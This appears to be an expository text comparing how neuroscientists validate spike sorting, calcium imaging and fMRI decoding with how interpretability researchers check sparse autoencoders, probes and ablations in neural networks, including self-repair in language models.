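By 2020, many automatic sorters were in use, and their developers had usually tested them on different data with different measures. Magland, Jun and colleagues (2020), in *SpikeForest, reproducible web-facing ground-truth validation of automated neural spike sorters*, ran ten of them on 650 recordings from eleven laboratories. The recordings came from three sources:

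- *Paired recordings*, as in the rat experiment, usually give the true spikes of only one cell each.
- *Simulated recordings* give the true spikes of every cell, and they supply most of the roughly 35,000 known cells.
- *Recordings sorted by hand* have no ground truth, so they only show how well a program agrees with people.

For each known cell, Magland and colleagues found the sorted group that matched it best. They measured the match by

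$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{matched}}{\text{matched} + \text{missed} + \text{false}}$$

This is the intersection over union of the two sets of spikes. In the earlier example, with 810 matched, 190 missed and 90 false spikes, it is 74%. The averages covered only cells whose spikes had a peak at least eight times the noise, so they don't describe performance on weak signals.

No sorter was best everywhere. These are some of the results from March 2020, for 13 sets of recordings:

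| Sorter | Sets where it was among the most accurate | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| SpyKING CIRCUS | 10 | ranked much lower by the number of cells with accuracy above 0.8 |
| IronClust | 8 | especially good on simulated recordings and when the electrode drifted |
| KiloSort2 | 6 | could handle weaker signals than others, but often crashed |
| MountainSort4 | 6 | especially good with one to four wires |
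| Klusta | few | much less accurate on most sets, but found the most cells above 0.8 in the hand-sorted one |

The ranking depends partly on the benchmark's scoring method, which considers only the best match for each known cell, so reporting cells that don't exist doesn't lower a sorter's score. KiloSort2 reported the most nonexistent cells in the simulated recordings. Researchers can't detect this problem with a paired recording, because they don't know the other cells near the electrode.

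On paired recordings, most sorters had much lower precision than recall, but on simulated recordings precision was often higher than recall. Magland and colleagues take this as a sign that the simulations do not yet reproduce the firing and noise of real tissue. Low precision can make two cells seem to interact when they do not, and a researcher who relied on simulations could underestimate that risk.

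However, real ground truth is scarce. One set of paired recordings had 15 known cells, of which only 11 had signals strong enough for any sorter. Wrongly merging or splitting a single group could change a sorter's average accuracy by 0.05, enough to decide which sorter came first.

Most laboratories have no ground truth for their own recordings, so they judge each sorted group of spikes by indirect signs of quality. On one set of simulated tetrode recordings, Magland and colleagues tested how well three of these signs predict accuracy: signal strength, firing rate, and the number of spikes that follow another too closely. For the sorter IronClust, strong signals and few closely spaced spikes predicted high accuracy. For KiloSort2 and MountainSort4, only the firing rate predicted accuracy. A rule for discarding bad groups that works with one sorter may therefore fail with another.

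The developers of at least four of the sorters, including SpyKING CIRCUS and IronClust, used the benchmark to improve their software. They could have fitted their programs too closely to the test recordings, but Magland and colleagues consider this a small risk because the recordings are so varied and all settings are public. Prior use of the data did matter for MountainSort4, which came first on the hand-sorted recordings. Those recordings came from the same source as data used in its development.

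### Fluorescence as a stand-in for spikes

When a cell fires, calcium flows into it. Neuroscientists can make cells produce a protein, such as one of the GCaMP family, that glows more brightly when it binds calcium. A microscope can then film hundreds of cells at once. Researchers can tell which cell each signal comes from, apart from some stray light from the surrounding tissue. But the brightness rises and fades much more slowly than a spike, so spikes in quick succession merge into one rise.

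Researchers calibrate the fluorescence signal by filming a cell while a pipette against its membrane records every spike. *Relationship between simultaneously recorded spiking activity and fluorescence signal in GCaMP6 transgenic mice* (Huang, Ledochowitsch and colleagues, 2021) reports such recordings from excitatory cells in mice bred to produce the protein GCaMP6. *Fast and sensitive GCaMP calcium indicators for imaging neural populations* describes paired recordings from the visual cortex of living mice, covering 136 cells with a newer family of proteins, jGCaMP8, and 23 cells with an older protein for comparison. The researchers took 122 images a second and subtracted the stray light. All three versions of jGCaMP8 responded strongly even to single spikes.

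A clear average response does not guarantee that every single spike is detectable. With a pipette, researchers know when each spike occurred and can average over many of them, which removes most of the noise. In an ordinary experiment, the software has to find each spike in a noisy trace. Suppose it reports a spike whenever the brightness exceeds three standard deviations of the noise, and the noise follows a bell curve:

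| Situation | Average rise, in standard deviations of the noise | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| One spike, few cells in view | 4 | 84% |
| One spike, a quarter of the light per cell | 2 | 16% |
| Two spikes together, a quarter of the light per cell | 4 | 84% |

The second row could describe a microscope that divides its time among four times as many cells. Each cell then gives a quarter of the light, which doubles the noise relative to the signal. Lowering the threshold to two standard deviations would detect half of the single spikes, but at 30 images a second it would raise false alarms from about two a minute to about 41.

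Missing single spikes distorts a cell's apparent selectivity as well as its total spike count. If a cell fires two spikes together for horizontal lines and one for vertical lines, its true preference is two to one. With a quarter of the light, the software detects a response to horizontal lines about five times as often as a response to vertical lines, so the cell looks much more selective than it is. A cell that fires only single spikes may look almost silent.

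The conditions of a calibration therefore matter as much as the protein. In *Genetically Encoded Green Fluorescent Ca2+ Indicators with Improved Detectability for Neuronal Ca2+ Signals*, Ohkura, Sasaki and colleagues (2012) detected 100% of individual spikes with two proteins called G-CaMP6 and G-CaMP8, which are not the similarly named ones above. They recorded from slices of brain tissue, where a microscope can concentrate on a few cells and the tissue hardly moves. Their result does not show what fraction of spikes would be detected when filming a large population in a living animal.

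### When a calibration does not carry over

Several programs try to recover spikes from fluorescence. OASIS, the default in two widely used software packages, needs no training on known spikes. CASCADE, by Rupprecht and colleagues, is a neural network trained on paired recordings, and it can estimate a cell's absolute firing rate. That estimate depends on how much the training cells brighten with each spike, which varies with the fluorescent protein, how much of it the cell contains, and the cell's size and chemistry.

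For example, one spike might brighten the training cells by 10% but cells of another type by only 5%. If a cell of the second type brightens by 20%, and the brightening from each spike adds up, the calibration gives two spikes when there were four. The program's estimates still distinguish this cell's strong responses from its weak ones, but its estimated firing rates will be half the true ones, and any comparison between the two types of cell will be wrong.

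CASCADE's training data came mostly from the mouse cortex and included no cells from the spinal cord. For *Spike Rate Inference from Mouse Spinal Cord Calcium Imaging Data*, researchers made new paired recordings of excitatory and inhibitory spinal cells and retrained CASCADE on them. They tested each retrained model on a cell left out of its training. This test shows whether the calibration works for another cell from the same kind of data, but not whether it works for a cell type that the recordings didn't include.

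Researchers have also repeated the calibration for individual cell types. *Visual Processing by Calretinin Expressing Inhibitory Neurons in Mouse Primary Visual Cortex* reports the first comparison of fluorescence with spikes in one class of inhibitory cell. The two had a correlation of 0.82 over 54 measurements, but these came from only four cells, one of which did not belong to the class. The cells' selectivity for the orientation of moving stripes, calculated from spikes and from fluorescence, had a correlation of 0.73. With four cells, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong 27% of the time. The check is good evidence that these cells' fluorescence follows their firing, but it provides little evidence about whether fluorescence gives the right selectivity.

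A new protein raises the same problem as a new cell type, because its brightness may rise and fade at a different speed. *Precise calcium-to-spike inference using biophysical generative models* compares its own method with versions of CASCADE trained either on data for the matching cell type or on jGCaMP8f recordings alone. Calibration has thus become specific to a cell type or a protein.

Simulated traces are an easier way to get known spikes. *Calcium Imaging and the Curse of Negativity* uses them to compare five programs by the correlation between inferred and true spikes. It also warns that the microscope's frame rate often makes such inference unreliable. At 30 images a second, one image covers 33 milliseconds, in which a bursting cell can fire several times. A simulation contains only the effects its designers included, so it cannot show how brightly an untested type of cell glows.

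### Viewpoint and identity in the face patches

Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood flow and oxygen, both of which rise where cells are active. Each voxel of a scan can contain hundreds of thousands of cells. Researchers often train a classifier on the pattern across many voxels to infer what a person or animal is seeing. This method, called multivariate pattern analysis, does not measure single cells, so it is uncertain how its results relate to what the cells represent.

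Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015), in *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA*, tested this in the face patches of macaque monkeys, a well-mapped set of brain areas that respond to faces. According to Discover's *Single unit recordings reveal limitations of fMRI MVPA*, the monkeys saw pictures of five men, each from five viewpoints. Dubois and colleagues tried to decode the viewpoint and the man's identity from fMRI patterns and from single-cell recordings.

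| | From single cells | From fMRI patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | decodable | decodable in all face patches |
| Identity | very strongly represented in the patches nearest the front of the brain | not decodable |

The contrast was most striking in a patch called AL, where the cells carry information about both identity and viewpoint. A researcher with only the fMRI results would have correctly concluded that AL represents viewpoint, but might have wrongly concluded that it ignores identity. The fMRI result for identity was a false negative, unlike the dead salmon result, which was a false positive.

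Dubois and colleagues attribute the difference to how the cells are arranged. Cells that prefer the same viewpoint tend to lie close together, but cells that prefer the same person cluster only weakly. To see why this matters, suppose for simplicity that a voxel contains 100,000 cells, each of which prefers either man A or man B. If the two kinds are mixed at random, one will typically outnumber the other by about $\sqrt{100{,}000}$, or 316 cells, which is 0.3% of the voxel. If clustering means that 55% of the cells in this voxel prefer A, the difference is 10,000 cells, or 10%.

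The voxel's response therefore differs between the two men about 30 times as much when the cells are clustered, although the cells are equally selective in both cases. A classifier can add up small differences from many voxels, but only if the scanner's noise doesn't hide them. An electrode records each cell separately, so how the cells are arranged doesn't affect a decoder that uses single-cell recordings.

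This comparison is looser than a paired recording, because it matches the two methods by species and brain area, not spike by spike. The explanation is also an inference from the cells' responses, since nobody can rearrange the cells and repeat the scan. *Resting fMRI functional connectivity reflects fluctuations in inhibitory interneuron activity* reports a closer match, with 157 cells recorded in the face patches of five macaques during fMRI scans. Each animal's wire tips were inside a volume about the size of one voxel. However, the animals sat in darkness, so the recordings do not test the decoding of faces.

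Researchers can sometimes decode face identity from fMRI. *Successful Decoding of Famous Faces in the Fusiform Face Area* reports decoding which of two famous faces people were seeing from a face-selective area of the human brain. This does not conflict with the failure in macaques, because the species, faces and brain area were all different. The macaque failure applies to one way of measuring one set of areas and is not a general limit on decoding identity.

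A decoder's failure is stronger evidence that information is absent if the decoder would usually succeed when the information is present. Suppose a researcher thinks an area is equally likely to represent identity or not, and the decoder falsely detects identity 5% of the time when the area doesn't represent it. If the decoder would detect identity 80% of the time when the area does represent it, a failure lowers the probability that the area represents identity from 50% to 17%. If the decoder would detect it only 10% of the time, a failure lowers the probability only to 49%, which is almost no evidence of absence.

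Decoding one variable successfully doesn't show why decoding another failed. Decoding viewpoint showed that the scans and the classifier worked, which rules out the simplest reasons for the failure to decode identity. But it did not show that they could detect a variable when the cells that prefer its different values are intermixed, and only single-cell recordings revealed that identity was such a variable.

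## Where the comparison with neuroscience holds and where it fails

Spike sorters and sparse autoencoders both take a signal in which many sources overlap and split it into parts that should correspond to something real. Most of the checks neuroscientists run on such tools have counterparts in artificial networks, though some are only loosely similar.

| Check in neuroscience | Nearest counterpart in networks | Main difference |
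|---|---|---|
| Recording one cell with a pipette and a tetrode at once | Comparing a feature's activation with a neuron's on the same text | The pipette gives the tetrode's right answer, but a neuron is not the right answer for a feature |
| Simulated recordings with known spikes | Planted features, and sparse networks with readable neurons | Small, since both depend on the designer's assumptions |
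| Calibrating fluorescence against spikes | None | Software reads every activation directly |
| Comparing fMRI patterns with single-cell recordings | Comparing a probe on a whole layer with single neurons | A voxel blends its cells, while a probe receives each neuron's value |
| Correcting for the number of tests | The same correction, plus a repeat of the analysis on random networks | Nobody can randomise the wiring of a brain |
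| Silencing or destroying tissue | Ablation | Ablation changes only its target, and the network's weights do not adapt afterwards |
| None | Training the network again with a penalty on some property | Nobody can develop the same brain twice |

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) pair findings from neuroscience and interpretability on selectivity, unused information and compensation after damage.

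### Selective cells and the information in a population

A cell is selective for a variable if its average response differs between the variable's values. A population can carry a variable even if none of its cells is selective for it. Suppose a monkey sees object A or B and then takes one of two memory tests, recognition or recall:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, recognition | 0 | 1 |
| A, recall | 1 | 1 |
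| B, recognition | 1 | 0 |
| B, recall | 0 | 0 |

Both cells average 0.5 in each test, so neither is selective for the test. But the pair of values is different in each of the four cases, so the two values together always identify the test. Neuroscientists say that cell 1 has nonlinear mixed selectivity, because its response to the test depends on the object.

Hu and colleagues cite a 2013 study that recorded 237 cells in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys as they did a task with two tests. The researchers added noise to each cell's responses until its average response was the same in both tests. A decoder could still identify the test from the responses of the whole population.

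The example also shows a limit of linear probes. Any weighted sum of the two cells' responses has the same average in both tests, so no threshold on it can separate the tests. A linear probe would be right in at most three of the four cases, while a decoder that identifies the object first would be right in all four.

How mixed the cells' selectivity is may depend on training. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that, over several days of exposure to a complex task, cells' selectivity changed from random and nonlinearly mixed to minimal and structured. The structured activity then supported applying the learned rule to new stimuli. A survey of selective cells can therefore give different results early and late in learning, much as the carriers of a Python construct kept changing while OpenCoder trained.

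In networks, researchers have also asked whether selective units matter more than others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, borrowed a selectivity index from neuroscience:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class of images that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all other classes. A unit with averages of 3 and 1 scores 0.5, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1. The researchers set units to zero one at a time in image classifiers and measured how much the loss rose.

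In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was 0.095, close to zero. In a network trained on small photographs, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. Measuring selectivity with mutual information instead of the selectivity index gave similar results.

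These results concern selectivity for whole classes, such as "dog". A unit in an early layer that detects edges would score low on the index even if every later layer depended on it. Morcos and colleagues note that they did not test selectivity for simpler features like edges, so their result doesn't extend directly to neurons that detect a word or a piece of grammar.

Later evidence is mixed. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes a study that confirmed the result for single units but, after removing many units cumulatively, found signs that selectivity is beneficial. Redundancy among the units could explain the difference.

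*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) explains a further limit of single ablations: they show what happens when a unit is removed from a network that trained with it, but not whether the network needed to learn selective units at all. Leavitt and Morcos therefore added a penalty on class selectivity to the training loss, and no experiment on an animal can make the equivalent change. In a follow-up, they found that less selective networks were more robust to naturalistic corruptions of their input.

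### Information that behaviour does not use

The comparison holds best for decoding. Hu and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson decoded the category of objects people were viewing from activity across broad parts of the visual system. Only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the objects. Similarly, the two 2021 papers on probing found that a property can be easy to decode from a language model but unimportant for the task.

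Evidence about which activity causes behaviour is stronger in artificial networks than in human volunteers. Activity that predicts behaviour may only accompany the activity that causes it, and this possibility is hard to rule out in humans. In a language model, a researcher can change the activity along the decoded direction and check whether the output changes accordingly.

### Damage and recovery in zebra finches

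Interventions have their own problems, as an example from neuroscience shows. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) disabled Nif, a brain area in the zebra finch's song circuit, in two ways. When they destroyed it in five birds, the birds resumed singing two days later, and their songs were much the same as before. When they silenced it with a drug, also in five birds, the birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were as unstructured as those of young birds just starting to learn.

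The lesions show that the learned song does not depend on Nif, although one would conclude that it does from the drug experiment alone. Nif excites another area, HVC, which is thought to generate the timing of the song, and suddenly losing this input disrupts HVC.

Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC before and after destroying Nif on one side of the brain. Spontaneous activity in HVC fell sharply but returned within hours. The song returned to its original form by the second day. By the third, HVC's activity during song differed from the original by no more than normal drift in the recordings. Practice cannot explain the recovery in the birds with lesions on both sides, because they had not sung in the meantime. The researchers' simulations suggest that HVC's cells adjusted their own excitability to make up for the lost input.

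They found the same mismatch in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing the motor cortex ruined the skill. They later destroyed the same area in one of these rats, and ten days afterwards the rat performed as well as before.

Normal behaviour after damage doesn't prove that the circuit works as it did before. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted inhibitory cells in HVC. The birds' song stayed normal for a day or two, bore no resemblance to the original by the tenth day, and later recovered, although neuronal activity returned only in part.

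Another part of the brain can also take over from a damaged one. Two areas of the primate brain, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, can each trigger rapid eye movements. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, explains that animals have only brief difficulties if they permanently lose one of these areas, but lasting difficulties if they lose both. Removing only one area at a time would make both look unnecessary, and the same would happen with two interchangeable neurons in a network.

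### Self-repair in language models

Language models show something similar within a single run. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. A head's *direct effect* is the amount that its output adds straight to the logit of the correct next token. If later components ignored the head, ablating it would lower the logit by exactly that amount. The difference is the self-repair:

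$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit, but replacing its output with its output on unrelated text lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair on ordinary text in models of several families and sizes, mostly in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

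Part of it involves no response from any later component. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so $S$ falls to a smaller value $S'$ and all the logits grow:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

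If the logit is 10, the direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, only because the division has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that the change in the division makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they consider this figure only a rough guide.

Some neurons also partly offset the effect of ablating an attention head. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, for a net effect of 0.3. Ablating the head also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. In Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. The neurons that compensate differ between prompts, so a fixed list of them isn't enough to correct for the effect.

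Hu and colleagues compare self-repair to the finch experiments because in both cases the result of an intervention includes the response of the rest of the system. But silencing Nif made it look more important than it is, whereas self-repair makes a head look less important than its direct effect suggests. HVC also recovered over hours and days as its cells changed, while a language model compensates within the same run, with its weights fixed. Ablating a component and then continuing training would be closer to the lesions.

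Self-repair could distort a comparison of neurons with features if later layers compensated more for the loss of one than of the other. Rushing and Nanda did not test this. They expect self-repair to affect circuit searches less than exact measurements of importance, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that even a large error rarely changes which ones are selected. Borderline components could still be wrongly included or left out.

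Some researchers advise against setting components to zero, because this changes the length of the residual stream vector more than other ablations do. However, Morcos and colleagues found that in image classifiers, setting units to their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero. So the safest kind of ablation seems to depend on the network.

### What exact access provides

Neuroscientists spend much of their effort on measurement errors that don't occur in artificial networks, such as misjudging how many spikes produced a flash of fluorescence or failing to notice that an electrode has drifted.

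Interventions are also far more precise in artificial networks. Otchy and colleagues had to show that their drug had not spread from Nif to HVC, so they injected the same dose a fraction of a millimetre above Nif and closer to HVC, which left the song intact. When they tried to destroy Nif with an electric current, they succeeded in only four of 11 birds. Rushing and Nanda could ablate one head at a time on a million tokens and restore the intact model after each run.

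Network researchers lack an independent check that neuroscientists have. A pipette and a tetrode record a cell separately, so if their spike times match, that is evidence that both are right. A dictionary feature is calculated from the same activations it is checked against, so some agreement is guaranteed. If 100 neurons vary independently and equally, and are summed with random weights, the sum's strongest correlation with any one neuron will typically be about 0.27, positive or negative. Researchers can account for this by comparing a feature's correlations with those of random directions, as some studies of neurons and SAEs did.

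The other difficulty is that checking features against individual neurons doesn't settle whether the features are correct. A spike sorter estimates which cell fired, and a pipette recording can check that estimate. There is a definite number of cells near a wire, so a sorter that reports more is wrong. Researchers who train one SAE with 16,000 features and another with 65,000 have no correct number to compare them with. Kantamneni and colleagues say they test SAEs on practical tasks because there is no ground truth for the concepts that a language model uses.

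A brain cell is a physical object with a membrane, wherever it is in the brain. A coordinate in a network is a comparable unit only where there is a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such basis, so its coordinates can't serve as individual neurons against which to check a probe or feature.

### A microprocessor with every transistor on record

If limited access to the brain were the main obstacle in neuroscience, its methods should work on a system that researchers can access completely. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles, while it ran three video games. They could record every transistor and disable any of them, and engineers already knew how the chip worked.

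Disabling the transistors one by one revealed some that only a single game needed. A chip has no parts for particular games, so it would be a mistake to conclude, by the usual reasoning, that these are the transistors for *Donkey Kong*. If only one of three games subtracts, damage to the part that subtracts will stop only that game, but a fourth game might need the same part. The other standard analyses found patterns in the data but did not recover the chip's known organisation.

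Jonas and Kording's study is good evidence that complete and exact data are not enough to understand a system. The result covers only the analyses they chose and three games, so it does not show that access to such data is useless. Researchers who study artificial networks can also test a proposed mechanism by using it to predict new behaviour, as Gao and colleagues did with their bracket-counting circuit. Unlike a language model, the chip was already understood, so Jonas and Kording could see that the analyses had failed.

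### Proposals for shared standards

In *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021), Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky draw on neuroscience to argue that a probe's design should follow from a stated goal. The design includes how complex the probe may be and whether it predicts a property from the activity or the activity from a property. A complex probe is acceptable if the goal is only to learn whether information is present, but testing whether a simple readout could use that information requires a simple probe.

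Hu and colleagues cover the whole path from a measurement to a claim about a mechanism. They propose five principles, along with a general rule that researchers should ask how far any result depends on the way they measured it:

- *Object:* Treat the choice of neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis, and test it against other levels.
- *Use:* Distinguish information that is present from information that the computation uses.
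- *Role:* After showing that a component has an effect, find out what it does.
- *Organisation:* Work out how the components' roles depend on one another.
- *Stability:* Look for what stays the same across conditions and training runs, then reconsider the choice of object.

While a mouse waits to make a movement, cells on both sides of its motor cortex are active in a way that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity was disturbed but soon returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. It took both experiments to show that either side can hold the plan and restore it in the other. Researchers can test for the same arrangement in an artificial network by ablating two components separately and then together.

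Most of the principles match problems that network researchers have already met. For example, Hu and colleagues support the principle of stability with the finding that individual SAE features often fail to recur, even though the space they cover does recur. They illustrate their principles with past studies but do not test whether following the principles reduces wrong conclusions. They also set no thresholds, such as how large an effect must be or which null it must exceed.

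### Single axes in brains and networks

Mixed selectivity might suggest that single cells are an arbitrary way to describe a population's activity. If they are, rotating the activity so that each new unit is a blend of the old ones would lose nothing important. A linear decoder that uses all the units would be equally accurate after the rotation, so its accuracy can't show whether single cells are an arbitrary choice.

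In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024), Khosla and colleagues tested whether the axes defined by individual units are arbitrary by comparing unit responses across systems. Arbitrary axes should not line up from one system to another. In both vision and hearing, they found that brains and trained networks consistently favoured certain axes, and that the networks' axes partly matched those of the brain. This supports using single units as a reference, but a favoured axis can still carry a mixture of meanings.

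### Sparse autoencoders on models of brain recordings

Researchers combine the two kinds of indirect measurement when they apply an SAE to a network trained on brain recordings. Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Black Boxes* with POYO+, a transformer that predicts what a mouse is seeing or doing from calcium imaging of its visual cortex. They expanded 64 coordinates near the transformer's output into 192 features and allowed only a fixed number to be active at once.

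Passing the transformer's activations through the SAE lowered its accuracy on the direction and speed of moving stripes from about 45% to just over 40%. Guessing gives 12.5% for direction and 20% for speed. The features were more selective than the original coordinates. A typical feature responded strongly to 40% of the combinations of direction and speed, compared with 90% for a typical coordinate. Removing the features for one direction mainly harmed predictions of that direction.

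Freeman and colleagues built these selectivity maps from the directions and speeds that the transformer predicted, not from the stripes that the mice saw, so the maps describe the transformer more than the mouse.

They also removed the features associated with one type of inhibitory cell. Decoding accuracy for that type fell from 73% to 56%, while accuracy for another type did not change significantly. POYO+ was never trained to name cell types, so the accuracy comes from a separate classifier fitted to the features. The test therefore shows which features the classifier depends on, not whether the transformer uses them. Freeman and colleagues say that accuracy did not fall further because some features still carried information about both types.

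The results would support a claim about the mouse's brain only if the fluorescence follows the cells' spikes, the transformer relies on the same activity as the brain, and the features reflect what the transformer computes. Ablating the features for one direction tests only the last of these conditions.
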